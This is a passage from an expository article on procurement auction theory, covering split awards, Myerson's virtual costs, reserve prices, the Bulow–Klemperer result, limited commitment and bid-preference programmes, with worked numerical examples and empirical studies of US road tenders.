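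Suppose the lowest bidder gets 70% of the work and the second-lowest gets 30%. Three suppliers have costs of 10, 20 and 40 for the whole job. The first supplier sells 70% if it reports less than 20, 30% if it reports between 20 and 40, and nothing above that. Its payment is therefore

$$10 \times 0.7 + (20-10)\times 0.7 + (40-20)\times 0.3 = 7 + 7 + 6 = 20.$$

The second supplier receives $20 \times 0.3 + (40-20)\times 0.3 = 12$.

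Brown University's lecture notes *Myerson's Optimal Auction Design* (2025) give an equivalent formula that makes this calculation easier. The buyer pays for each share of the work at the reported cost at which the supplier would lose that share. The first supplier would lose 40% of the work at 20 and the remaining 30% at 40, so it receives $0.4 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 40 = 20$.

| Award | Cost of the work | Suppliers' gains | Buyer pays |
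|---|---|---|---|
| All to the lowest bidder | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 70% and 30% | 7 + 6 = 13 | 13 + 6 = 19 | 32 |

The split adds 3 to the cost of production but 12 to the buyer's bill. The first supplier makes a profit of 13 from 70% of the work, compared with 10 from all of it. With a single winner, it would earn nothing if it reported more than 20, but under the split it could still sell 30% of the work at a price of 40, so the buyer has to pay it more to report its low cost.

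This calculation needs a third supplier. With only two, the higher bidder would get 30% of the work no matter what it reported, so the area under its quantity curve would be infinite. Archer and Tardos proved that truthful payments can guarantee suppliers against loss only if this area is finite. A buyer with two suppliers must therefore cap the reports it will accept. Guaranteeing the higher bidder a share can still be expensive. With a cap of 100, the suppliers with costs of 10 and 20 would receive 38 and 30.

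### A smoother way to split

Garimidi, Neuder and Roughgarden (2026), in *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions*, studied split awards for blockchain networks, which buy computing work from anyone who offers it and depend on having many independent providers. In their rule, supplier $i$ gets the share

$$q_i = \frac{r_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j r_j^{-\alpha}},$$

where the buyer chooses $\alpha > 0$. A very large $\alpha$ gives almost everything to the lowest bidder, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives almost equal shares. A supplier's share always falls as its report rises, so truthful payments are available if the area under the curve is finite.

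With $\alpha = 2$ and the same costs of 10, 20 and 40, the shares are 76%, 19% and 5%. Production costs 13.3, about the same as under the 70/30 split, but the payments are 26.6, 8.2 and 3.9, for a total of 38.7. The buyer pays more because a supplier never loses its whole share, however high its report. Refusing reports above 100 lowers the total to 33.8. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the area is infinite and the buyer has to cap reports.

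Garimidi and colleagues proved that with $n$ suppliers and $\alpha \ge 1$, production costs at most $1 + (n/\alpha)^{1/\alpha}$ times the minimum. They also showed that the worst case has one cheap supplier and rivals who all have the same higher cost. For three suppliers and $\alpha = 2$, the bound is 2.2, but production actually costs at most 1.37 times the minimum. It reaches that level when the two rivals cost 2.7 times as much as the cheap supplier. If the rivals are more expensive than that, they lose work so quickly that the total cost falls.

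A supplier can exploit the rule by bidding under several names. If the supplier with cost 40 submits ten bids of 40, its share rises from 5% to 33% and its gain from 2.0 to 13.6. A government that knows its contractors can prevent this, but an open network may not be able to. Garimidi and colleagues also doubt that bidders would understand the payment formula well enough to see that reporting their true costs is in their interest.

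They therefore considered two alternatives that are not truthful, and analysed them assuming that suppliers know each other's costs. The first keeps the same shares but pays each supplier its own bid for the work it does. In equilibrium, no supplier gets more than $1 - 1/\alpha$ of the work. With 16 suppliers, none more than twice as expensive as the cheapest, and $\alpha = 4$, production costs at most 40% more than the minimum. Suppliers can still gain by using false names.

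The second alternative removes that problem. The buyer offers a fixed budget, suppliers pay to compete for it, and each gets a share of the work and the budget in proportion to its payment, so splitting one payment among several names makes no difference. If the budget is twice the lowest cost, then in equilibrium production costs at most 25% more than the minimum. But a supplier that misjudges its rivals can lose money, which never happens when it reports honestly under the truthful rule.

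### When the area is hard to compute

To find the area, the buyer has to know how much the supplier would have sold at every higher report, which may be difficult if each selection takes a long calculation. Archer and Tardos pointed out that suppliers who care about average profit will still report truthfully if the payment is random but its average follows the formula. For example, the buyer could draw a number $z$ uniformly at random between the report $r$ and the cap $\bar c$, rerun the selection with $z$ in place of $r$, and pay $r\,q(r) + (\bar c - r)\,q(z)$. This payment has the right average and never leaves an honest supplier with a loss.

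That method needs one extra run for each supplier. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) gives a general procedure that turns any suitable selection rule into a randomised truthful mechanism with essentially a single run of that rule.

### Revenue equivalence

The lemma also applies to averages. Let $Q(c)$ be the share of the work that a supplier with cost $c$ expects to win, and $P(c)$ the payment it expects, averaged over its rivals' costs. If costs are independent, a supplier with cost $a$ that imitates one with cost $b$ expects $Q(b)$ and $P(b)$. In any equilibrium, this imitation cannot increase the supplier's expected gain, so the two inequalities hold for $Q$ and $P$. Each supplier's expected gain is again a constant plus the area under its $Q$ curve.

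The buyer therefore pays the same on average under two auction formats if both always select the same suppliers and give a supplier with the highest possible cost the same expected gain. This is the **revenue equivalence theorem**. Myerson derived it as a corollary of the lemma, and Vickrey's earlier comparison of auction formats is a special case.

The theorem can be used to find out how suppliers bid when the winner receives its own bid. Take two suppliers with costs uniform between 0 and 100, and suppose the cheaper one always wins. A supplier with cost $c$ wins with probability $(100-c)/100$, so its expected payment must be

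$$P(c) = c\,\frac{100-c}{100} + \int_c^{100}\frac{100-z}{100}\,dz = \frac{100-c}{100}\left(50+\frac{c}{2}\right).$$

Its expected payment is also its probability of winning times its bid, so the bid must be $50 + c/2$.

To check that this is an equilibrium, suppose the rival bids by this formula. The rival's bid is then uniform between 50 and 100, and a supplier that bids $b$ in that range expects to gain $(b-c)(100-b)/50$. This gain is largest at $b = 50 + c/2$.

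The lower of the two costs averages 33.3, so the buyer pays an average of $50 + 33.3/2 = 66.7$. In the second-price auction it pays the higher of the two costs, which also averages 66.7. A third supplier brings the average payment down to 50, as before, and a fourth to 40.

A buyer can't avoid the premium for a split award by changing the auction format either. With three suppliers whose costs are uniform between 0 and 100, truthful payments for the 70/30 split average 65, compared with 50 for a single winner. If the buyer paid suppliers their own bids instead, they would bid above their costs, and the buyer would still pay 65 on average.

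The theorem doesn't cover these two formats when suppliers' costs come from different distributions, because the formats may then select different suppliers. To lower its average bill in the independent-cost model, a buyer must change whom it selects or reduce the gain of the highest-cost supplier. If that gain is already zero, the buyer can only change the selection rule, which it does using virtual costs.

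### Testing a proposed rule

A buyer can test whether a proposed mechanism is truthful by holding the other reports fixed and gradually raising one supplier's report.

First, a supplier's share of the work must never rise when it reports a higher cost. Archer and Tardos give an example of a sensible-looking rule that fails this condition. A buyer wants three jobs, of sizes 20, 11 and 11, finished quickly. It assigns the largest first and gives each job to the firm that would finish it soonest. Two firms work at almost the same speed, and each firm's cost is the time it spends. The faster firm gets the job of size 20, and the slower one gets the other two, which total 22. A firm can therefore get more work by claiming to be slightly slower, so no payments can make this rule truthful. Archer and Tardos fixed a related rule by assigning some jobs by lottery, so that a firm's expected work falls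 as its reported cost rises. The resulting schedule takes at most three times as long as the shortest possible one.

Second, a supplier's own report may affect its payment only by changing how much it sells. Pay-as-bid tenders fail this check. So does a rule the US Medicare programme once used, which paid winners the median winning bid, because a winner could move the median with its own bid.

A rule can pass both checks and still not be truthful. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, adds the condition that an honest report must give the supplier its best outcome at the prices it faces. When the supplier's share drops at some report, its payment must fall by exactly that report times the drop in share. In the 70/30 split, the first supplier's share falls by 40 percentage points at a report of 20, and its payment falls by 8, from 20 to 12. The third-lowest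 price that Vickrey considered for a single winner fails this condition. With rivals at 20 and 40, the payment falls by 40 at a report of 20, instead of by 20.

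## Minimising what the buyer expects to pay

Each selection rule needs its own payments, so it is hard to see directly which rule minimises the buyer's average payment. Myerson solved this by writing the average payment in terms of the selection rule alone.

Myerson worked with a seller. If a bidder's value $v$ has distribution $F$ and density $f$, its **virtual value** is

$$v - \frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

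The seller's expected revenue equals the expected virtual value of the winner. The seller should therefore choose the bidder with the highest virtual value, and keep the object if that is below the seller's own value for it. When bidders' values are uniform between 0 and 100, the virtual value is $2v-100$, which is positive only above 50, so a seller with no use for the object should refuse bids below 50, as in Myerson's earlier example. With $n$ bidders, the seller keeps the object with probability $(1/2)^n$.

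### From average payments to virtual costs

For a buyer, start with one supplier whose cost lies between $\underline{c}$ and $\bar c$. Let $Q(c)$ be its probability of winning with cost $c$, averaged over its rivals' costs. If the supplier gains nothing at cost $\bar c$, Myerson's lemma gives its expected payment:

$$P(c) = c\,Q(c) + \int_c^{\bar c} Q(z)\,dz.$$

The buyer doesn't know $c$, so it averages over all the costs the supplier might have:

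$$\int_{\underline c}^{\bar c} P(c) f(c)\,dc = \int_{\underline c}^{\bar c} c\,Q(c) f(c)\,dc + \int_{\underline c}^{\bar c}\!\left(\int_c^{\bar c} Q(z)\,dz\right) f(c)\,dc.$$

The last term adds up $Q(z)f(c)$ over all pairs in which $c$ is below $z$. As written, it fixes $c$ and runs through every $z$ above it. We can also fix $z$ and run through every $c$ below it. The densities $f(c)$ of those lower costs add up to $F(z)$, so the double integral equals $\int Q(z)F(z)\,dz$. Renaming $z$ as $c$ and combining the two terms gives

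$$\int_{\underline c}^{\bar c} \left[c + \frac{F(c)}{f(c)}\right] Q(c) f(c)\,dc.$$

The bracket is the **virtual cost**, written $\varphi(c)$. Summing over all suppliers shows that the buyer's expected spending equals the expected virtual cost of whoever supplies, for every Bayesian truthful mechanism that leaves the highest-cost suppliers with no gain. If they do gain, the buyer pays that gain on top, so *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (2026) states the result for procurement as a lower bound on what the buyer pays.

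We can check this with the road tender, where the three suppliers' costs are uniform between 0 and 100, so $F(c)/f(c) = c$ and the virtual cost is $2c$. The lowest cost averages 25, so the winner's virtual cost averages 50, which is also the buyer's average payment in the second-price auction. Luton and McAfee (1986), in *Sequential Procurement Auctions*, state the general result that the expected second-lowest cost equals the expected virtual cost of the lowest-cost firm. In a single auction, the payment and the winner's virtual cost can differ widely. With costs of 60, 75 and 90, the buyer pays 75 while the winner's virtual cost is 120.

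Now suppose the job is worth $V$ to the buyer, which might be the cost of doing it in-house. The buyer's expected surplus is

$$E\Big[\sum_i \big(V - \varphi_i(c_i)\big)\,q_i(c)\Big].$$

Payments no longer appear in this expression, so the buyer can choose the best $q$ separately for each combination of costs. It buys from the supplier with the lowest virtual cost if that virtual cost is below $V$, and otherwise from nobody.

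Payments can make truthful reporting optimal under this rule if the cost distributions are **regular**, meaning that virtual cost rises with cost, because a supplier that reports a higher cost then never improves its chance of winning. If a distribution is irregular, the buyer must first adjust the virtual costs by ironing. Paying each winner its threshold payment makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy, so suppliers need no beliefs about their rivals. The buyer still expects to pay no more than it would under the best Bayesian truthful mechanism.

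Researchers now apply the same method to purchases of data and online content. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples* (2026), a buyer's expected payment to a data seller is the average product of the number of samples bought and the virtual cost per sample. In *GenAI vs. Human Creators*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2025) consider a platform that buys content from human creators and uses generative AI to produce more from it. To minimise its spending, the platform replaces each creator's reported cost with the virtual cost, finds the cheapest combination that meets demand, and pays creators by the formula in Myerson's lemma.

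### What the extra term measures

Suppose a buyer can buy one unit from each of 100 small suppliers, whose costs are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and must offer them all the same price. At a price of 50 it buys 50 units for 2,500. To get a 51st unit it must offer 51, which brings the total to 2,601. The extra unit therefore costs the buyer 101, made up of 51 for the new supplier and 1 more for each of the other 50. If a unit is worth 100 to the buyer, it should stop at 50 units, even though the 51st supplier would accept 51.

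A buyer facing one supplier with an unknown cost has the same problem, with probabilities in place of quantities. If it offers a price $t$, it buys with probability $F(t)$ and spends $t\,F(t)$ on average. Increasing the offer slightly raises the probability of buying at the rate $f(t)$ and average spending at the rate $F(t) + t f(t)$. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the virtual cost, $t + F(t)/f(t)$. The term $F(t)/f(t)$ is therefore the extra rent per additional purchase that the buyer must give the supplier in the cases where its cost is below $t$.

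Bulow and Roberts (1989), in *The Simple Economics of Optimal Auctions*, found this interpretation for a seller, showing that a bidder's virtual value is the marginal revenue of a monopolist whose demand curve is the bidder's distribution of values. The auction designer's problem is then almost the same as that of a monopolist who charges different prices in different markets. They also used the buying version, in which a broker buys from a seller whose cost is unknown and treats the virtual cost as a marginal cost. "Marginal outlay" may be a clearer name than "marginal cost", since it is the addition to the buyer's spending, and the supplier's production cost is only part of that.

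This also explains why the buyer in the earlier single-supplier example turns away a supplier with cost 70 even though the job is worth 100. A mechanism that buys when the cost is 70 must also pay the supplier more when the cost is lower, and those extra payments bring the buyer's cost for the purchase to 140.

### The best reserve price

When all suppliers have the same regular distribution, the lowest virtual cost belongs to the supplier with the lowest actual cost. The optimal auction is then the reverse Vickrey auction with a reserve price $R$, set so that

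$$R + \frac{F(R)}{f(R)} = V.$$

The cheapest supplier wins if its cost is below $R$, and is paid the runner-up's cost or $R$, whichever is lower. The buyer therefore acts as an extra bidder who bids $R$, as Myerson described for the selling case. If costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100 and the job is worth 100 to the buyer, the condition is $2R = 100$, so the buyer bids 50.

With two suppliers, this reserve raises the buyer's average surplus from 33.3 to 41.7:

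| Suppliers with costs below 50 | Probability | Average surplus without a reserve | Average surplus with a reserve of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| One | 1/2 | 25 | 50 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Overall | | 33.3 | 41.7 |

"Without a reserve" means that the buyer accepts any cost up to 100. All of the improvement comes from the second row, where the winner would receive its rival's cost, averaging 75, without the reserve. But with the reserve, the buyer purchases nothing one time in four.

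The buyer can get the same average result by paying the winner its own bid, as long as it keeps the reserve of 50. The reserve makes suppliers bid lower, even those whose costs are far below 50. In an example adapted from one that Bulow and Roberts work out for a seller, a supplier with cost 20 facing one rival bids 60 without a reserve and 44.4 with it. Without the reserve, the supplier could hope to win with a high bid if its rival's cost was also high, but the reserve rules out any bid above 50.

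A more valuable job calls for a higher reserve. If the job is worth 160, the buyer should accept costs up to 80, and if it is worth 200 or more, it should exclude nobody. The reserve does not depend on the number of suppliers, however. A small change in $R$ matters only when every supplier but one has a cost above it, and the buyer is then effectively making an offer to a single supplier. With $n$ suppliers, the derivative of the buyer's expected surplus with respect to $R$ is

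$$n\,(1-F(R))^{n-1}\,\big[(V-R)\,f(R) - F(R)\big].$$

The number of suppliers appears only in the positive factor outside the bracket, so it cannot affect where the derivative changes sign. *Setting Optimal Reserve Prices using Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives this argument for a seller and shows that it also holds when the number of bidders is random. A buyer can therefore set its reserve before it knows how many firms will bid.

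The buyer does need to know the distribution of costs. Suppose a buyer who values the contract at 100 assumes that a single supplier's cost is uniform between 0 and 100, when it is actually uniform between 40 and 100. The buyer offers 50, which the supplier accepts one time in six, for an average surplus of 8.3. The best offer is 70, which would give an average surplus of 15. Myerson pointed out that such mistakes reduce the auctioneer's profit but that bidders still have an incentive to report truthfully, because the payment formula does not contain the probability densities once the selection rule is fixed.

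A buyer with very little information can still do reasonably well. *Recurring Themes in Auction Theory and Mechanism Design* (Quint, 2023) describes a result of Roughgarden's for a seller who faces one bidder and has seen one earlier value drawn from the same regular distribution as the bidder's. If the seller sets that value as the price, it gets at least half of the best possible expected revenue. Similarly, a buyer with one supplier could offer a price equal to a cost it had learned from a similar firm. If costs are uniform between 0 and 100 and the job is worth 100, the buyer's average surplus is 16.7, two-thirds of the 25 it could get if it knew the distribution.

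### One more supplier or the best reserve

The reserve matters less as competition increases. In the same example, the buyer's average surplus is:

| Suppliers | Without a reserve | With a reserve of 50 | Chance that the reserve prevents a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 41.7 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 50 | 53.1 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 60 | 61.3 | 1/16 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 67.2 | 1/32 |

The buyer gets 41.7 with two suppliers and the best reserve, but with three suppliers and no reserve it gets 50 and always has the job done. In every row, the buyer gets more without a reserve than it does with the best reserve in the row above. Bulow and Klemperer (1996), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations*, proved that this holds generally. A seller expects more revenue from a plain auction with $n+1$ bidders than from any mechanism with $n$ bidders, even with full power to make binding commitments.

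Quint gives a short proof that also works for a buyer. Let $X_i = V - \varphi(c_i)$ be the buyer's surplus from supplier $i$, counted at virtual cost. With $n$ suppliers and the best reserve, the buyer's expected surplus is the average of the largest of $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and zero, because the buyer can decline to buy. With one more supplier and no reserve, it is the average of the largest of $X_1, \dots, X_{n+1}$, so $X_{n+1}$ takes the place of zero.

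A supplier's virtual cost averages $\bar c$, since a buyer that always bought from that supplier would have to pay $\bar c$ every time. If the job is worth at least $\bar c$, then $X_{n+1}$ is at least zero on average. It also varies, and the buyer uses the new supplier only when $X_{n+1}$ is the largest. In the uniform example, $X_{n+1}$ is equally likely to be anywhere from $-100$ to $100$. If the largest $X$ among the existing suppliers is 20, the option of walking away adds nothing, but a new supplier raises the average to 36. If it is $-20$, the option of walking away raises it to 0, and a new supplier raises the average to 16.

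Adding a supplier is sometimes worse for the buyer than making a single supplier an offer of 50. If the first supplier's cost is below 50, the buyer gains 50 from the offer but an average of 45.8 from an auction with two suppliers and no reserve. If that cost is above 50, the buyer gains nothing from the offer and an average of 20.8 from the auction. Bulow and Klemperer used the selling version of this example to explain why their proof compares marginal revenues instead of prices.

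The theorem requires suppliers with independent costs from the same regular distribution. The newcomer must also be "serious", meaning that its cost is certain not to exceed the value of the job to the buyer. If a second supplier is serious with probability $p$, the auction without a reserve yields $33.3p$, which exceeds 25 only if $p$ is above three-quarters. The required probability is lower when more suppliers are already competing. Adding a third supplier is worth more than setting the best reserve for two if the third is serious more than half the time, and adding a fourth is worth more than setting the best reserve for three if the probability is above about 31%.

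When the conditions hold, a buyer should usually look for suppliers before estimating the cost distribution. Bulow and Klemperer say that in procurement, competitive bidding will yield lower average prices than negotiating with fewer suppliers. They also consider a seller who negotiates with $n$ bidders first and keeps the right to hold an auction with $n+1$ if the talks fail. The seller does no better this way than by holding the auction straight away. By the same reasoning, a buyer would refuse a discount that a favoured supplier offers in return for cancelling the tender.

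A buyer needs more extra suppliers when the purchase is larger. Bulow and Klemperer's result requires $K$ extra bidders when a seller has $K$ identical units and each bidder wants one. *The Competition Complexity of Auctions* (Eden, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2016) extends the result to a seller with $m$ different goods. If $n$ bidders value each good separately and the values are independent and regular, the VCG mechanism needs at most $n+2m-2$ extra bidders to match the best possible revenue. For ten bidders and five goods, that is up to 18 more.

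The comparison also takes the number of bidders as given, although firms often have to spend money before they can bid. A strict reserve may then deter some of them, which is another reason to avoid one. But bidding costs also weaken the case for a simultaneous auction, because several firms may pay to prepare bids when only one can win. Bulow and Klemperer later found that approaching bidders one at a time is more efficient in this situation, since each can see the earlier bids before deciding whether to enter. A seller who captures enough of that efficiency gain does better than with an auction.

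### Walking away

A reserve price works only if suppliers believe that the buyer will buy nothing rather than pay more than the reserve. Suppose the buyer offers its single supplier 50 and the supplier refuses. The buyer now knows that the cost is between 50 and 100, and its best new offer is 75. But a supplier with cost 40 that foresees this will also refuse the first offer, since it would gain 10 by accepting and 35 by waiting.

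*Auctions with Limited Commitment* (Liu, Mierendorff and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much an auctioneer loses in this way. In its model, the seller can commit to a reserve price for the current auction, but can always hold another if the object remains unsold. Delay hurts both sides because they discount later gains. The paper studies the limit as the time between auctions approaches zero.

In the buyer's version of the two-bidder example, a buyer without full commitment can achieve an average surplus of at most 38.3, compared with 41.7 under full commitment and 33.3 without a reserve. To achieve this, the buyer starts with a reserve of 55.6 and raises it gradually towards 100. Only suppliers with costs below 33.3 bid immediately. A supplier with a cost of 40 could make a profit at 55.6 but waits for a higher price, even though its rival may bid first.

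Liu and colleagues proved, for a broad class of distributions, that an auctioneer without commitment and with three or more bidders can do no better than to hold an auction with no reserve immediately. A gradually changing reserve delays some trades, which reduces the total gain to be shared. In the uniform example with no reserve, the buyer gets half of that gain when there are two suppliers and two-thirds when there are three. With three suppliers, the buyer therefore bears more of the loss from delay and has less rent left to recover.

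A buyer with only one supplier may find it easier to stay firm than a buyer with several. If the buyer gives in once, its only supplier may expect it to keep giving in until the price reaches 100, which would leave the buyer with nothing. Because the buyer fears this outcome, it can hold its offer close to 50. A buyer with several suppliers has a much better fallback, since it can always end the process with an auction that has no reserve, and suppliers know this.

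The buyer may also be tempted to break its commitment after a successful auction. Luton and McAfee observed that in a sealed-bid tender the buyer can usually work out the winner's cost from the winning bid, and could then offer to pay only that cost. Firms that expect this will bid higher. *Sequential Procurement with Limited Commitment* (Fugger, Gretschko and Pollrich, 2019) studies a buyer who uses an auction to choose a long-term supplier and may later renegotiate the contract. Pay-as-bid auctions did badly in both the theory and the experiments, because suppliers may all submit the same high bid to conceal their costs.

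Luton and McAfee thought that governments could commit more easily than other buyers, since they can pass laws that bind themselves and that courts enforce. In practice, governments do not always bind themselves so strictly. The Texas transportation department may cancel a highway tender if the lowest bid exceeds its engineers' estimate, but only if it also concludes that readvertising the job could bring a significantly lower bid. Ma, Marmer and Xu (2026), in *Managing Procurement Auction Failure*, examined Texas maintenance contracts from 2001 to 2003. Among tenders with 9 to 12 potential bidders, between 13% and 44% of winning bids were above the estimate.

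Enforcing the estimate as a reserve might have been a mistake, because it may have been too low. Ma and colleagues calculated that 71% of firms' possible costs were above it, and the department had to complete it months before the bids were opened.

As a different safeguard, some governments cancel tenders that attract too few bids. The Czech Republic requires at least two bids and China three. Ma and colleagues modelled the Texas tenders as if a two-bid rule applied, because only about 2% of the auctions in the data had a single bidder, while the firms' entry rates implied 28% to 30%. They then used the estimated model to predict the effect of a reserve price. For tenders with 9 to 12 potential bidders, the predicted probability of failure fell from 44–51% to 23–26%. Predicted procurement costs fell by 2.0 to 3.7% of the engineers' estimate.

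These results come from simulations and depend on the assumption that bidders expected single-bid tenders to fail, but the explanation for them is plausible. Preparing a bid costs money, and each potential bidder entered only 13% to 19% of the time. Under a two-bid rule, a sole bidder has wasted its effort, so fewer firms enter. With a reserve price instead, a sole bidder can still win, and the reserve limits what the government pays it.

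## Treating unequal suppliers and irregular cost distributions

When suppliers' costs come from different distributions, the supplier with the lowest virtual cost may not have the lowest cost. Suppose a job is worth 200 to the buyer. Supplier A's cost is uniform between 0 and 100, so its virtual cost is $2c$. Supplier B's cost is uniform between 40 and 140, so $F(c)/f(c) = c-40$ and its virtual cost is $2c-40$. If A's cost is 50 and B's is 65, their virtual costs are 100 and 90, and B wins. B could have reported up to 70 before its virtual cost reached 100, so it receives 70.

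Here the buyer pays 5 more than in a reverse Vickrey auction, where A would have won and received 65, and the work costs 15 more to do. But the buyer has to choose its rule before it sees the reports, and this rule saves money in other cases. In effect, it subtracts 20 from B's report before comparing it with A's, so A competes as if B's costs lay between 20 and 120. If A's cost is 50 and B's is 90, A wins under either rule, but it receives 70 under this one and 90 in the Vickrey auction.

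| | Lowest cost wins | B has an advantage of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's average payment | 85.6 | 82.9 |
| Average production cost | 46.4 | 47.9 |
| Chance that B wins | 18% | 32% |

(In both columns the buyer never pays A more than 100, A's highest possible cost.)

To see why the best advantage is 20, suppose the buyer raises it to 21. The buyer saves 1 whenever A wins at a price set by B's report, which happens 48% of the time, and pays 1 more whenever B wins, which happens 32% of the time. In another 0.8% of cases, the job moves from A to B and the buyer pays about 20 more. The average saving of 0.48 equals the average extra cost of 0.32 + 0.16, so the buyer gains nothing from the increase.

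With uniform distributions, the advantage depends only on the suppliers' lowest possible costs, not on their average costs. A supplier whose cost is uniform between 0 and 200 has a virtual cost of $2c$, like A, so it gets no advantage over A, although it costs twice as much on average. Myerson explained this for a seller, whose optimal auction discriminates against bidders with a higher maximum value to discourage them from understating values close to that maximum. A buyer similarly discriminates against suppliers that could be very cheap, because they have the most to gain by exaggerating their costs.

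An optimal auction can select a bidder whose value is certain to be lower than its rival's. In a selling example from Bulow and Roberts, one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 10 and the other's between 10 and 30. An ordinary ascending auction brings in 5 on average, and adding the best single minimum price, 15, raises this to 11.25. The optimal auction brings in about 12.1, partly by sometimes selling to the first bidder. When the values are 8 and 17, the first bidder wins and pays 7.

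### Preferences for domestic firms

Many governments favour domestic suppliers, and economists had usually treated these preferences as a form of protection, like tariffs. McAfee and McMillan (1989), in *Government procurement and international trade*, used Myerson's theory to show that a preference can also lower the government's bill. Under a mild condition on the cost distributions, if domestic and foreign costs are equally spread out but domestic costs are higher on average, the cheapest policy always favours domestic firms. If domestic firms have the cost advantage, the government should favour foreign ones.

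With uniform costs, the best handicap is half the gap between the two groups' lowest possible costs, as in the example of A and B. It doesn't depend on how many firms bid. A government that uses sealed bids has to apply the preference to bids instead of costs, and the best percentage then varies slightly with the number of firms. McAfee and McMillan simulated tenders in which foreign costs were uniform between 100 and 200 and domestic costs were higher by some percentage. The best preference was about a third of the cost difference. It was about 4% when domestic firms were 10% more expensive, and 17% or 18% when they were 50% more expensive.

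With two domestic and two foreign firms, the best preference reduced the government's average payment by only 0.2% in the first case and 1.5% in the second. Preferring the wrong group can increase the payment by much more. With two domestic and five foreign firms, a 25% preference for domestic firms that were already 10% cheaper raised it by 9.6%. Excluding foreign firms, which left two domestic firms, led to even larger increases: the government paid 25% more than under a 10% preference when domestic costs were 10% higher, and 55% more when they were 50% higher.

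These calculations assume that the government cares only about its own spending. If it values domestic firms' profits as much as its own money, it should always favour them, because rent paid to a domestic firm is no longer a loss. It should then compare the domestic firm's actual cost with the foreign firm's virtual cost. If A is a foreign firm with a cost of 50 and B is domestic, B should win at any cost below 100. McAfee and McMillan acknowledged that their model leaves out the wider economy, where such preferences may draw too much investment into industries in which the country is relatively inefficient.

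### Bid preferences in California highway contracts

The theory assumes a fixed set of bidders, but a handicap can also change which firms bid. Krasnokutskaya and Seim (2011), in *Bid Preference Programs and Participation in Highway Procurement Auctions*, studied this effect using 697 state-funded road contracts that California advertised between 2002 and 2005. The state wanted 25% of its procurement money to go to small firms. When it compared bids, it reduced each small firm's bid by 5% of the lowest bid from a large firm, but it paid winning small firms their full bids.

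Small firms won 39% of the contracts but only about 15% of the money, because they mostly won small jobs. The preference changed the winner in 5% of cases. These figures don't show what the programme cost, since firms would have bid differently without it. Krasnokutskaya and Seim therefore built a model in which each firm first compares the cost of preparing a bid with the profit it expects from bidding. If it decides to bid, it learns what the job would cost and how many rivals it has, and then chooses its bid. They used the model to infer the firms' costs from the observed bids and entry decisions, then simulated other discounts.

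Preparing a bid cost an estimated 2.2% to 3.9% of the value of the job. Small firms usually had higher construction costs than large ones, but on rural road work their costs were often lower.

In the simulations, the 5% discount increased the state's total spending by about 0.5%, with changes ranging from a 0.9% fall to a 2.4% rise across project types. Each small firm became 2 to 7 percentage points more likely to bid and each large firm 3 to 5 points less likely, so the total number of bidders barely changed. Small firms' expected profits rose by 10% on average, and large firms' fell by 8%. About half of the increase in small firms' chances of winning came from the changes in which firms bid.

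Accounting for firms' decisions about whether to bid also reversed the advice about which firms to favour. On a typical medium-sized urban road repair, small firms had higher costs. If the same firms always bid, the cheapest policy would be a 20% discount for small firms, which would save 0.1%. Once firms could choose whether to bid, that discount raised the cost by 3.2% because it drove away large firms, which provided most of the competition. The cheapest policy was then a 50% discount for large firms, which kept small firms out and saved 2.2%. In four of the five sample projects, choosing the best discount for a fixed set of bidders would have increased the government's costs.

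The same mistake affects programmes with social aims. Krasnokutskaya and Seim estimated that a discount of about 15% would meet California's 25% target and raise spending by 1.4%. An analyst who ignored participation would recommend a 45% discount and predict the same 1.4% increase, but spending would actually rise by 6.6%.

Earlier evidence suggested a higher cost for the existing programme. *Are bid preferences benign?* (Marion, 2007) compared California's state-funded contracts with federally funded ones, which had no small-business discount, and found that winning bids were 3.8% higher on the state-funded contracts. The federal contracts had their own preference scheme, which restricted the choice of subcontractors, and the two sets of projects differed in other ways, so Krasnokutskaya and Seim doubted that the discount explained the whole difference. Their estimate avoids this comparison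 but depends on the model of entry and bidding.

A preference may work better where bidding is cheap. Mummalaneni (2023), in *Affirmative Action as a Cost Cutting Tool in Procurement Markets*, studied Virginia's purchases of standard goods such as canned food and office paper, which firms can bid on without a costly investment. Officials could choose a bid from a preferred group even if it wasn't the lowest, but they rarely accepted a much higher price, and the median discount was below 1%. Mummalaneni estimated that a stronger preference, varied from one auction to the next, would have cut spending by about 12% compared with no preference.

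This applied only in the first year of the data, when the preferred group consisted of small, women-owned and minority-owned firms and had much higher costs than the other firms. In the second year only small firms qualified, the two groups had similar costs, and the potential saving disappeared, as the theory predicts. However, the 12% is a simulated figure, and Virginia never tried the stronger policy.

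Jehiel and Lamy, in *Discrimination in Procurement Auctions*, found that when the set of potential entrants is large, the buyer shouldn't discriminate among entrants, even if they come from different groups. It should handicap only incumbents, whether they are strong or weak. One explanation is that new firms keep entering until their expected profit only just covers the cost of bidding. This leaves no rent for the buyer to capture from entrants, so handicapping them only makes the choice of supplier less efficient. Incumbents will take part anyway, so they still earn rent that a handicap can reduce.

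### Fairness, equal treatment and disguise

A supplier that offers the lowest price and loses may reasonably feel that the buyer has treated it unfairly. The cost-minimising handicap does not depend on which firms deserve help, although governments often defend preferences as help for disadvantaged firms. It may favour foreign firms or large ones, as it did on the California road repair. McAfee and McMillan argue that if the government wants to direct more business to a particular group, a price preference does so more cheaply than excluding everyone else, because the other firms continue to compete.

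The law may forbid favoring some suppliers over others. California and Michigan prohibit preferential treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in public procurement, and World Trade Organization and European Union rules require equal treatment of suppliers. But Deb and Pai (2017), in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions*, proved that an auction can apply the same rules to every bidder and still produce almost any discriminatory outcome, including that of Myerson's optimal auction.

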